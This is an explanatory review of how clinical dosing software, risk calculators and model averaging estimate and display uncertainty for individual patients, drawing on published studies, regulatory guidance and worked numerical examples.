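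VentPlan, a program from the early 1990s, applied a similar approach to breathing machines. *The design and implementation of a ventilator-management advisor* (Rutledge, Thomsen and colleagues, 1993) describes a network of probabilities that converted a patient's diagnoses into distributions over physiological parameters. A mathematical model then predicted the effects of different settings, and VentPlan recommended values for four of the ventilator's controls. One of its designers, Lewis Sheiner, had co-written a 1979 paper on forecasting drug levels in individual patients. Maier and colleagues cite that paper as a source for the most-probable-value method.

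### What the screens show

Most dosing programs draw the patient's predicted concentration over time, and some add a band around it. Kantasiripitak, Van Daele and colleagues compared ten programs in *Software Tools for Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (2020). All ten reported the patient's estimated parameters and drew a graph. Five (BestDose, ID-ODS, InsightRX Nova, MwPharm++ and TDMx) also reported the probability of reaching the target. None let the user set the required probability, so a doctor could not, for example, ask for the lowest dose with a 90% chance of reaching the target.

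Most of the ten tools recommended one regimen, but InsightRX Nova gave a table of regimens for the user to choose from. Kantasiripitak and colleagues surveyed 22 experts, who rated an easily understood dosing recommendation among the most important features.

The Swiss program Tucuxi has moved towards giving users a single answer. *Toward a Clinical Decision Support System for Monitoring Therapeutic Antituberculosis Medical Drugs* explains that Tucuxi's graphs showed percentiles around the predicted concentration, but users had to choose a dose and write the report themselves. Experienced pharmacologists could do this, but many hospitals have none. The team therefore built Tucuxi-CDSS, partly for tuberculosis clinics in Tanzania.

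Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues (2026), in *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System*, show its report for an invented patient on imatinib, a cancer drug. The graph has a line for the predicted concentration and a shaded band with percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. Beside it are warnings about the data, one recommended regimen and a written justification. The program finds the most probable parameters, predicts the concentration for each allowed regimen and gives each a score:

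score = 1 − (log predicted − log target)² / (½ log upper limit − ½ log lower limit)²

For the invented patient, the program recommended 400 mg every 12 hours in place of 450 mg once a day. It predicted a concentration of 1,067.72 µg/L just before a dose, though no dosing model can justify two decimal places. The target was 1,000, within limits of 750 and 1,500, so the score is about 0.96 out of 1. The formula uses only the single predicted value, so a regimen with a wide band could score as well as one with a narrow band. The limits are also open to dispute, since the team's own cancer project uses a range of 1,100 to 2,000 µg/L, under which the recommended dose would be slightly too low.

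Newer calculators often still use the most-probable-value method. *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing* describes one such calculator for children under three who have had a liver transplant. The calculator shows the typical patient's parameters next to the child's own and compares the predicted exposure on the current and recommended doses.

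Clinicians also need to know what a band represents. Maier and colleagues draw one band for uncertainty about the patient's true neutrophil count and a wider one that also includes measurement error. Clinicians need the wider band to check whether a new laboratory result fits the forecast, but the narrower one is better for judging whether the true value is safe. A third kind of band shows how much concentrations vary across the population, and it doesn't narrow as the patient's results come in.

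### When the band is wrong

A posterior can be precise but wrong if the patient doesn't resemble the population behind the prior. Suppose the typical clearance in the population is 4 L/h, but a patient's blood level suggests 2 L/h. If researchers built the model from patients who were very similar to one another, the prior is narrow and might carry as much weight as the level. The software would then estimate clearance at about 2.8 L/h and recommend about 1,400 mg a day. If the true clearance is 2 L/h, that dose would give a daily exposure of about 700 mg·h/L.

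This is a practical concern for patients who are underrepresented in research. *Bayesian Estimation of Vancomycin Exposure and Population Pharmacokinetics in Obese Patients* tests two programs, one of which uses priors from general adult populations. Choosing a better model isn't simple, since *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* counts about 90 published population models for vancomycin. *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations* describes a tool that picks a model for each kind of intensive care patient. On new data, its predictions were off by 28% on average, compared with 30% for the best single model. Other researchers average several models or update the population model as new patients are treated.

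Mistimed blood samples can do more damage, because the error enters through the patient's own data. In the example with two possible clearances, a patient who clears 6 L/h has a level of 18.6 mg/L four hours after the first dose, and a patient who clears 2 L/h has the same level after twelve hours. If a nurse samples the first patient at four hours but the chart says twelve, the software will put almost all the probability on 2 L/h. It will recommend 1,000 mg a day, which will give a true exposure of 167.

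Rigamonti and colleagues cite estimates that staff take up to 60% of samples for drug levels at unsuitable times. Tucuxi-CDSS checks for impossible dates and compares each result with the range expected in a typical patient. Results between the 90th and 99th percentiles trigger a warning, and more extreme results trigger a stronger one. The mistimed 18.6 would fall at about the 96th percentile of the population in the first example, so it would trigger the milder warning. A correct result of 18.6 from a patient with failing kidneys would trigger the same warning.

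The team tested these checks on 60 virtual patients whose records contained deliberate errors. The program detected 53% of the errors and a human expert 45%, but the program raised false alarms in 17% of sound records, while the expert raised none. The program brought 55% of patients into the target range, against 37% for the expert, but it moved four patients out of the range after failing to spot corrupted data, which the expert never did. Rigamonti and colleagues say that the resulting exposures were generally tolerable.

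The third danger is a wrong model of how the drug moves through the body. Palta-Hill, Engelhardt and Tam (2026), in *Compartment-driven Gaussian processes for uncertainty quantification of pharmacokinetic exposures*, simulated a drug that passes back and forth between the blood and other tissues, then analysed the data with a simpler model that treats the body as one compartment. The 95% intervals contained the true exposure 72% of the time with five blood samples per patient but only 15% of the time with ten, partly because the extra samples narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

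Palta-Hill and colleagues propose a more flexible method that starts from the simple model but lets the concentration curve depart from it. With ten samples, the method's intervals contained the true exposure every time, though they were about twice as wide as the simple model's. The one-compartment analysis fitted each patient's samples separately, so programs that use a population prior might do better or worse than it did.

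### Whether patients do better

Most evidence for dosing software concerns drug exposure rather than health outcomes. Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 studies of Bayesian dosing in everyday care, all published since 2020 and 11 of them on vancomycin. Most of the studies that assessed exposure targets found that more patients reached them. Some also reported less kidney damage. Alghamdi did not formally assess the risk of bias because the studies differed too much.

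Reaching the target exposure is a weak measure of success, because software usually has to estimate the exposure. *Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model* (Hughes, Tong and Hughes, 2025), written entirely by employees of the company behind InsightRX Nova, reports that more patients reached the target after hospitals switched to a different default population model. But switching models can also change the estimated exposure for the same blood levels.

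The same caution applies to piperacillin, another antibiotic. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, reports that model-informed dosing raised the probability of reaching the target from 55% to between 83% and 94%. But the underlying study, *Individualization of piperacillin dosage based on therapeutic drug monitoring*, only calculated what six ways of adjusting the dose would have achieved, without giving patients the recommended doses.

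Randomised trials are few and small. Kantasiripitak and colleagues knew of two completed studies of the programs they compared, and both reported clinical benefits. More recently, Xiao, Chen and colleagues randomised 54 patients with severe infections in *Prospective evaluation of individualized vancomycin dosing based on a population pharmacokinetic model* (2026). If software cut the rate of kidney damage from 20% to 10%, a trial of that size would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

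*Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* (Gundlach, Kunkel and colleagues, 2026) compared kidney damage at a Würzburg hospital before and after it introduced this dosing, so other changes in care could explain any difference. All these studies compare one way of choosing doses with another, so even a clear benefit would not show whether seeing the distribution helps clinicians.

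## How uncertain is one patient's predicted risk, and do current tools show it?

Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, so clinicians can't check a predicted risk the way a dosing program checks its estimate of a patient's clearance against the next blood sample. Any distribution for the risk must therefore come from the model and the patients its developers studied.

### How developers calculate the distribution

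Most risk calculators use logistic regression, which multiplies each of the patient's characteristics by a coefficient and adds up the results on the log-odds scale. The developers estimated the coefficients from a limited number of patients, so the coefficients, and therefore the predicted risk, are uncertain.

In a Bayesian analysis, the coefficients have a posterior distribution. The software draws thousands of sets of coefficients from it, with more probable sets drawn more often, and calculates the patient's risk from each set. These risks form the posterior distribution of the patient's risk.

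*Predicting the amputation risk for patients with diabetic foot ulceration* (Hüsers, Hafer et al., 2020) used this method on 237 patients at a German wound centre, 75 of whom had an amputation within six months. For a patient with a shallow, medium-sized ulcer, the median risk was 4.4%, with a 95% credible interval from 0.2% to 13%. For a patient with a large, deep ulcer and very poor blood supply, it was 63%, with an interval from 37% to 86%. The model clearly separates these two patients, but the second interval spans 49 percentage points.

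A Bayesian model can also use results from earlier research. Only 29 of the 237 patients had a major amputation. With a vague prior, each grade of poorer blood supply multiplied the estimated odds of a major amputation by 1.6, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.9, which includes 1 (no effect). Hüsers and colleagues then built a prior from an earlier study's results, which they scaled down to be cautious. The estimate rose to 1.8, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.9.

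An ordinary logistic regression has no posterior, but the software that fits it also reports the variance of each coefficient and the covariance of each pair. Suppose a model has one predictor, x, with an intercept a and a coefficient b. The variance of the patient's log-odds is

Var(a) + x² × Var(b) + 2x × Cov(a, b)

For example, suppose the log-odds are a + bx, where x is the patient's age in standard deviations above the average. The estimates of a and b are −2.5 and 0.8, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.25 and no covariance. A patient of average age has a risk of 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.11. A patient two standard deviations older has a risk of 0.29, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. The older patient's interval is much wider because any error in b is doubled in the log-odds. For the same reason, patients with unusual characteristics get the least certain predictions.

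The variance formula takes the list of predictors as fixed, although developers often choose predictors by looking at the data. The bootstrap avoids this problem and works with any kind of model. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, describe it in seven steps, and one of their examples is a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 500 patients:

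1. Use the original model to predict the risk of each of the 500 patients.
2. Draw 500 patients at random from the same 500, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original development, including any choice of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each of the original 500 patients.
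5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store all the predictions together, so that each patient has one from the original model and at least 200 from the others.
7. Summarise each patient's predictions. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval, and the average distance from the original prediction shows how far the patient's risk tends to move.

The method treats the 500 patients as representative of the whole population, so resampling them imitates recruiting another 500. Of the original 500 patients, 35 died. By chance alone, the number of deaths in a resample would usually fall between 24 and 46, and the coefficients shift with it. The main drawback is computing time, since a developer has to build the model at least 200 more times, which is a serious obstacle for large neural networks.

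### Same population, different model

Riley, Pate and colleagues use the word "multiverse" for all the models that developers might have built from other samples of the same size. They compared two heart attack models with the same eight predictors, one built from all 40,830 patients in the GUSTO-I trial and the other from a random 500 of them.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
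| Deaths per predictor | about 356 | about 4 |
| Ranking of patients (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average movement in a patient's risk across refitted models | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Largest average movement for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Risks from refitted models for a patient first given 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |

The small model looks slightly better if judged only by its ranking score. This score is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. It averages over all patients, so errors for individuals largely cancel out. When the small model was refitted to resampled data, 95% of the ranking scores lay between 0.77 and 0.82, even though some patients' predicted risks changed greatly.

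Riley and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 10,000 refitted models and plotted the distributions for the same five patients. The large model's distributions were narrow. The small model gave one patient a 0.24 risk of death, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58. A clinician who saw only the 0.24 could not tell which model it came from.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the treatment threshold. If a doctor treats at a risk of 0.1, a patient whose risk the small model first put at 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold under a refitted model. An interval from 0.3 to 1 is very wide but would not affect the choice, because it lies entirely above the threshold. Unstable models can still do good on average, for example by directing statins to a group with more heart disease than the rest of the population.

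The simplest remedy is more data. Riley, Pate and colleagues put the minimum for the heart attack model at about seven deaths per predictor, which means 56 deaths, or about 800 patients. The small model had 500 patients. An informative prior like the one Hüsers and colleagues used can partly make up for a small sample, but developers rarely use one.

### CRASH and IMPACT

Doctors treating a traumatic brain injury can choose between two well-known risk calculators, CRASH and IMPACT. CRASH gives an interval with its prediction. IMPACT gives only a point estimate, but that doesn't mean its predictions are more certain.

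By a rough calculation, CRASH's interval for the hypothetical 54-year-old corresponds to an effective sample size of about 80. The doctor can use that number to decide how much weight to give the estimate relative to local experience, but would have to guess the weight when using IMPACT.

### Flagging patients whose interval crosses a threshold

Software can also use the distribution without showing it to anyone, by acting on the clear cases and sending the rest to a clinician. Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, tested this idea on the records of 8,439 people with cancer, predicting who would need emergency or hospital care within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. Their best Bayesian model ranked patients as well as a standard model did (0.807 against 0.806) and also gave a distribution for each patient.

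The threshold was 0.16, roughly the share of patients who needed such care. When patients were flagged if their mean risk was within one standard deviation of the threshold, 28% of patients were too uncertain to classify automatically. Using the 95% credible interval instead raised this to 46%. Clinicians would then have to review almost half the patients, which might be more than they could manage.

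The flag also doesn't reliably pick out the patients whose risk is most uncertain. A patient with a risk of 0.17 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.19 gets a flag, even though the estimate is precise and either choice would be about equally good. A patient with a risk of 0.45 and an interval from 0.17 to 0.75 doesn't get one, even though the estimate is very uncertain. The mean risk is still the right guide for a clinician who has to decide today, so the flag is useful mainly when the clinician can gather more information.

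Predictions were less certain for some groups. The typical standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients and 3.9 for White patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the small number of Black patients, who made up 2.8% of the total. Small numbers can't explain why predictions were also less certain for patients with stage IV cancer, the largest stage group.

Higher event rates in these two groups may be a simpler explanation for part of both differences, because standard deviations tend to be larger for risks nearer 0.5. About 22% of Black patients needed emergency or hospital care, compared with 14% of White patients. If the model were equally precise for both groups on the log-odds scale, the gap in event rates alone would make the standard deviation about 40% larger for Black patients, but it was 67% larger.

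In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian model to predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy. When they withheld the most uncertain quarter or third of predictions, the model's net benefit rose among the remaining patients. But the patients without predictions still need a decision, and they are probably the hardest to decide about, so this result doesn't show that withholding predictions improves care.

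### What the distribution leaves out

These methods all estimate how much a prediction might have changed if the developers had recruited different patients from the same population. A calculator can have a narrow interval and still be wrong for other reasons.

One problem is miscalibration. Riley and colleagues present a test of a breast cancer model on new patients. Those with a predicted 0.2 risk of recurrence within five years probably had an actual risk between 0.25 and 0.45. An interval calculated from the data used to build the model could easily miss that range. A test like this can also provide an interval. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 0.8, a clinician could expect between 78 and 100 to have a recurrence. But that interval applies to everyone with the same prediction, whatever their age or tumour type, so it is less informative about an individual.

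Bayesian models can be badly calibrated too. Fanconi and colleagues fitted one with a fast approximation to the posterior, and its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by 24 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point for their best model. For three example patients, the fast version put most of the probability close to 0 or 1, while the slower models' distributions stayed near their average predictions. A clinician shown only the fast version's curve would have no reason to suspect that the approximation was poor.

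Hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they take measurements. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much this could change the predicted risk for 100 patients in Leuven, Belgium, who had an ovarian tumour that might be malignant. They trained models on data from three hospitals (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), with six ways of handling measurements and missing values and 33 ways of building the model, for 594 combinations. Training each combination on 100 random samples gave 59,400 predictions for every patient.

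When only the training sample changed, the 95% range for a patient's predicted risk was 0.22 wide on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When everything changed, the average width was 0.39 even with 10,000 patients, and one patient's range was 0.99 wide. At a threshold of 0.1, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to operate when everything changed, compared with 1% when only the sample changed. The models ranked patients well throughout, with average scores of 0.92 to 0.93.

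An interval from a calculator built on a large dataset could therefore be about ten times too narrow. The 0.39 figure is specific to this case, though. Part of it comes from modelling choices, and 37% of the tumours were malignant, which leaves more room for predictions to vary than a rare disease would. Barreñada and colleagues also had to generate artificial patients to reach 10,000. But they used the same six predictors throughout, so they may have underestimated the total uncertainty. A hospital can reduce some of this uncertainty by checking the model against its own patients and adjusting it.

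They suggest that software could start by withholding predictions with an effective sample size below 10. This rule would withhold only the most uncertain predictions. The heart attack patient with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58 has an effective sample size of about 11, so the software would still show the predicted risk of 0.24.

The distribution also doesn't account for predictors missing from the model. A predicted risk of 0.2 means that about 20% of people with the same values of the model's predictors have the event. Adding a predictor divides those people into smaller groups with different risks, so the "right" risk for a patient depends on which predictors the developers chose. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a truly individual risk doesn't exist.

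Yang and colleagues' model separates parameter uncertainty from outcome variability. When they added a scan taken after radiotherapy, the model's estimate of outcome variability fell by 40% to 45%, so some of the apparent randomness was due to information the model lacked. The later scan may have helped by showing early signs of the inflammation itself, and a doctor planning the treatment wouldn't have that scan.

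### What tools in use display

Gray, Page and colleagues, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 systems from papers published up to March 2024. Each was in clinical use, had been tested in practice or was open to the public. Sixty-eight gave a probability, such as a 70% risk, without indicating how certain it was. The review cites only six that gave an interval, four around a probability and two around another kind of score. Only one development team tested whether the system's stated uncertainty made a difference, by checking whether an "unsure" category reduced missed cases.

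Two systems plotted the distribution of predicted risks across many patients and marked where the current patient fell. The spread of this curve is easy to mistake for the uncertainty in that patient's risk, but it shows how much predicted risks differ between patients. Even when the curve is wide, the marked patient's own risk estimate could be very precise or very uncertain.

Some displays didn't even make clear what their percentages meant. BASH-GN, a calculator for sleep apnoea, can give a result such as "30.9%, low risk". Gray and colleagues point out that this could be the share of similar patients who have the condition, the share of nights on which this patient has it, or the share of sleeping time it affects. An interval would be little help to a reader who doesn't know what the percentage means.

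Many systems also sorted patients into levels such as low and high risk. Only 35 of the papers explained how they did this. In 17 of those, the cut-off was arbitrary, so flagging intervals that cross it would be arbitrary too.

More recent papers suggest the same, though they don't provide a comparable count. Yang and colleagues report that almost all models of lung inflammation after radiotherapy give only a point estimate. *CURE-AI*, a proposal for designing uncertainty-aware medical software, criticises current systems because their displays, including probabilities and error bars, don't update as new information enters the patient's record.

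Part of the reason is that developers seldom release the information needed to calculate an interval. A published equation is enough for a point estimate, but an interval also requires the coefficients' variances and covariances, the full set of bootstrap models, or the original data. Without one of these, a hospital that builds a published equation into its records system can't add an interval later. Riley and colleagues want developers to release this information routinely.

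Riley and colleagues also consulted patients. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure had been, but accepted that its reliability might not matter when only one treatment is available. The researchers recommend that the uncertainty should be available for every model, but not that doctors should always present it to patients.

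Some newer software uses the uncertainty in one prediction about a patient to adjust another. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Parkinson's disease that predicts whether a patient's medication needs changing, then by how much. The system calculates a lower and an upper probability that a change is needed, and the further apart they are, the wider the range it gives for the dose change. In records of 631 hospital admissions, the dose ranges for the clearest cases were 38.9% narrower than those from a standard method. A neurologist who sees a wide range may not know that it reflects doubt about whether to change the medication at all.

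### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

In the United States, much of this software falls outside active regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when software for clinicians is not a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. To help developers meet this condition, the FDA recommends that they explain in plain language how the algorithm works, which patients the data came from and how well the algorithm performed in validation studies, including any groups in which its performance was untested or highly variable. The FDA also recommends that the software show relevant unknowns about the patient, such as missing or unexpected input values.

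None of these recommendations mentions an interval around the patient's own risk, so a developer could follow all of them and still show a single number. The advice about missing values is still valuable, because the intervals described above usually don't reflect missing data. In the ovarian tumour data, for example, 31% of patients had no result for one of the six predictors, a blood test.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. *FDA loosens the reins*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, reports that software producing a risk score could not qualify for the exemption under the 2022 guidance, and that the 2026 version drops this exclusion. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar data, provided it meets the other conditions. A program that predicts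 an event within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. Developers of long-term risk calculators therefore have little regulatory reason to add uncertainty intervals.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for high-risk systems to state the accuracy that users can expect. This accuracy describes performance over many patients, and the heart attack models show that clinicians can learn little from it about a single patient.

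Reporting standards apply to papers that describe a model, so they only indirectly affect what clinicians see on screen. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers on prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers early clinical tests of AI systems. Gray and colleagues found that these and similar standards don't consistently cover the uncertainty of a model's output or how a system presents it, mainly because most focus on development and testing.

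### Probabilities from language models

Clinicians can also ask a language-model assistant for a patient's risk. An answer of 20% is calibrated if about 20 of every 100 patients given that estimate have the event. Clinicians cannot judge calibration from how fluent the answer is.

In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) found that medical language models can be seriously overconfident. They trained models on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on another. An uncorrected model made confident mistakes on about 21% of the questions about the most serious conditions. They then ran each model several times with parts of it randomly switched off, adjusted its probabilities to match its past accuracy, and withheld low-confidence answers. Confident mistakes on the serious questions fell almost to zero, but more questions went unanswered.

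A much simpler correction, which softens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, calibrated models as well as the full method did. The full method did not help models that were already well calibrated. Hossain and colleagues also asked a small chat model the same question repeatedly and treated agreement between its answers as confidence, but this did not make the model safe.

These results are weak evidence about current assistants, because the models were much older and smaller and their probabilities referred to exam answers, which are either right or wrong. A direct test would give an assistant the records of several thousand patients with known outcomes, ask for each patient's risk, and compare the predictions with the outcomes. An assistant could also run a validated calculator and report its result, including the interval if there is one. An interval that the assistant makes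 up itself is not based on a posterior or bootstrap.

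## How can probabilities over competing models be calculated and shown?

Almost every risk calculator uses a single model. Gray and colleagues found that the developers of nearly all the systems they reviewed ignored uncertainty about the model, although they could have fitted many others to the same data. Analysts can account for this uncertainty with Bayes' theorem by treating the choice of model as another unknown and giving each candidate a probability. A bootstrap interval doesn't account for it, because every refitted model uses the same modelling procedure.

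### How the data favour one model over another

The *marginal likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data before anyone has seen them. Each possible value of the parameter θ gives the data some probability, and the marginal likelihood averages these over the model's prior distribution:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ, model) × p(θ | model) dθ

The *Bayes factor* is one model's marginal likelihood divided by another's. A *posterior model probability* is the probability of one model within a listed set, after the data are in. For two models, A and B, it is

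P(A | data) = P(A) × p(data | A) / [P(A) × p(data | A) + P(B) × p(data | B)]

where P(A) and P(B) are the models' prior probabilities. A longer list adds one term per model below the line. For any pair of models, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor.

In the earlier trial, six of ten patients responded. Suppose that in model A the new drug's response rate is exactly 0.3, like that of similar drugs, and in model B any rate is equally probable. Under A, six responses have a probability of 3.7%. Under B, every count from 0 to 10 is equally probable, so six has a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. The Bayes factor is about 2.5 in favour of B, and if the models were equally probable before the trial, B now has a probability of 0.71.

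If the response rate were 0.6, the probability of six responses would be 25%. Model B gives six responses a probability of only 9.1% because its prior also covers rates such as 0.05 and 0.95, at which six responses would almost never happen. The calculation therefore penalises a vague model without any extra rule. A version of B with the team's Beta(3,7) prior gives six responses a probability of 6.4%, and its posterior probability against A is 0.63.

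### One patient, two risks

Suppose two models predict a patient's risk of a heart attack, and the data favour A over B by 4 to 1. If the models started equal, their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Model A predicts a risk of 4% and model B a risk of 20%. *Model averaging* weights each prediction by the model's probability:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%

Neither model predicts a value close to 7.2%. The table shows the consequences at two treatment thresholds, with gains measured in units of the harm from one unnecessary treatment.

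| Threshold | Choice at 7.2% | Gain from treating if A is right | Gain from treating if B is right | Average gain from treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Treat | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| 10% | Don't treat | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.28 |

If the treatment threshold is 5%, the average risk is high enough to treat, even though there is an 80% chance that the patient's risk is 4%. If the threshold is 10%, the average risk is too low to treat, even though there is a 20% chance that the patient's risk is 20%.

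The average is enough for today's decision, but a clinician who sees only 7.2% can't distinguish this patient from one for whom both models predict 7.2%. Finding out which model is right would be worth 0.16 at the 5% threshold and 0.2 at the 10% threshold for this patient, and nothing for the other patient.

The average also doesn't show how much the choice depends on the weights. At the 5% threshold, the data would have to favour A by more than 15 to 1 before the clinician should withhold treatment. At 10%, the choice is less secure, because a different prior can reverse it. If the clinician's patients closely resemble the people used to build model B, the clinician might have given B a prior probability of 0.75. The same 4-to-1 evidence would then leave B with a probability of 0.43, the average risk would rise to 10.9%, and the clinician should treat. A clinician who sees only the 7.2%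 can't make this adjustment.

### Meta-analysis: four models at once

Model averaging is most developed in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. *Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis in Medicine* (Bartoš, Gronau and colleagues, 2021) defines four models by whether the treatment has an effect and whether the effect differs between studies, and gives each a prior probability of 0.25. Analysts usually choose one of the four beforehand and proceed as if it were true.

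The team used half of the Cochrane database's reviews with continuous outcomes, such as pain scores, to choose priors for the size of the effect and of the differences between studies. They then calculated the four models' probabilities for 2,406 meta-analyses from the other half.

| Does the treatment have an effect? | Does the effect differ between studies? | Average posterior probability | Share of meta-analyses in which this model did best |
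|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.19 | 28% |
| Yes | No | 0.22 | 24% |
| No | Yes | 0.24 | 17% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.36 | 32% |

The most complex model did best on average, but its probability rose only from 0.25 to 0.36. One reason is that the median Cochrane meta-analysis contains three studies, which is hardly enough to show whether effects differ between them.

Readers mostly want to know whether there is an effect, whichever model is right. The *inclusion Bayes factor* measures the evidence for an effect across all four models. It is the total posterior probability of the two models with an effect divided by the total for the two without, divided again by the same ratio before the data. In a review of five studies of potassium toothpaste for sensitive teeth, this factor was 219, which raised the probability of an effect from 50% to 99.5%. The factor for differences between studies was 3.5,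 which raised the probability of such differences from 50% to 78%. The effect averaged over the models was 1.08 standard deviations (0.69 to 1.41), compared with 1.19 (0.79 to 1.59) in the original review, and a dentist would probably draw the same conclusion from either estimate.

Results were less favourable to treatments for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death. A follow-up paper, *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses of binary and time to event* (Bartoš, Otte and colleagues, 2023), found that most such meta-analyses were more consistent with no effect, or with no differences between studies. The treatments may still work, since data from a few small trials may favour the simpler model only slightly.

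### What JASP draws

The free statistics program JASP lets users do these calculations without programming. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) describes its current display, in which a table lists each component, such as the effect, with its prior and posterior probabilities in columns headed P(M) and P(M|data), and its Bayes factor beside them. JASP obtains the probabilities by running a single simulation that moves between the models and counting how often it visits each one.

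Models without an effect put all their probability on exactly zero, which JASP draws as an upward arrow with its height measured on a separate probability axis. Models with an effect produce a density curve on the same graph. Comparing the heights of the arrow and the curve is misleading, because the arrow shows probability by its height and the curve shows it by the area underneath.

JASP can also report two estimates of an effect. The averaged estimate includes the chance that the effect is zero, which pulls it towards zero. The conditional estimate assumes that there is an effect. If the probability of an effect is 0.5 and the conditional estimate is a fall of 10 mmHg in blood pressure, the averaged estimate is 5 mmHg. A clinician needs the averaged estimate to decide whether the drug is worthwhile, and the conditional estimate to know how large the benefit would be if the drug works.

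Probabilities are easier to read than Bayes factors when the evidence is strong. Bartoš and Wagenmakers point out that probabilities of 0.999 and 0.998 are practically the same, but their Bayes factors are 999 and 499. JASP displays a warning that Bayes factors above 100 may be unstable, because the simulation samples the less probable models too rarely to estimate their probabilities accurately.

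### Averaging models for a vancomycin dose

Dosing software also has many models to choose from. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* cites a comparison of 31 vancomycin models in which the calculated share of patients on target differed more than threefold between models. The doctor or pharmacist usually picks one model, often because the patients it was built from seem similar to the patient being treated.

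Uster (2022), in *Novel approaches to improve model-informed precision dosing*, describes an alternative, which Uster and colleagues first published in 2021 and built into the program TDMx. It works in three steps:

1. Each candidate model estimates the patient's clearance and other parameters from the blood levels so far.
2. The program gives each model a weight according to how well it fits those levels.
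3. The program forecasts future levels with every model and averages the forecasts by weight.

The weight of each model is

exp(−½ × its misfit) / the sum of exp(−½ × misfit) over all models

If the misfit is minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, exp(−½ × misfit) is the likelihood, and the formula has the same form as the one for posterior model probabilities with equal priors. Uster found that this misfit worked best among four. Another of the four uses the squared differences between measured and fitted levels, and its weights are harder to interpret as probabilities because they depend on the units. For example, if the laboratory reports 12 mg/L and the fitted values are 11 for model A and 14 for model B, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. If A predicts an exposure of 520 and B predicts 640, the weighted average is 542. Expressing the same levels in milligrams per decilitre makes the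 two weights almost equal and raises the average to 580.

Uster tested the averaging with six models on 180 patients. The forecasts had no average bias and an imprecision of 30%. Used singly, the six models had imprecisions from 28% to 62%, so averaging was about as precise as the best of them. Averaging is still useful because a hospital usually doesn't know in advance which model will be best for its patients.

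Averaging helps most when the models err in opposite directions. Witta and Wicha (2026), in *Evaluation of a model averaging algorithm for model-informed precision dosing*, simulated 6,000 patients from six models that differed only in typical clearance, which ranged from 1 to 32 litres an hour. They then averaged different combinations of the models, using likelihood weights.

| Typical clearances of the models averaged (L/h) | Median error in forecast level |
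|---|---|
| All six, from 1 to 32 | −1.7% |
| 1 and 32 | 0.1% |
| 4, 8, 16 and 32 | −4.2% |
| 16 and 32 | −7.6% |

The pair of extreme models had the smallest bias, but this makes the pair look better than it was, because a median across patients can be close to zero when forecasts are too high for some patients and too low for others. The typical size of the error, ignoring direction, was fairly similar for all the combinations, at roughly 10% to 13%. When every model in a combination predicted levels that were too low, the average was also too low. Uster found the same problem in real patients with haemophilia A. Most of the available models overestimated how long the clotting factor would last, and the average only came close to the best model.

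These weights need at least one blood level. Before that, the standard method gives every model the same weight, even though the first doses matter most in a severe infection. *Machine Learning-Based Model Selection and Averaging Outperform Single-Model Approaches* (van Os, O'Jeanson and colleagues, 2025) used records of 343,636 American patients to estimate weights before the first blood level. Its program takes a patient's age, weight, height, sex and kidney function, and estimates the probability that each of six models will predict the first blood level to within 80% to 125% of the measured value. Individual models were this accurate for 36% to 49% of patients. Averaging the models by these probabilities outperformed every single model, as did picking the model with the highest probability for each patient.

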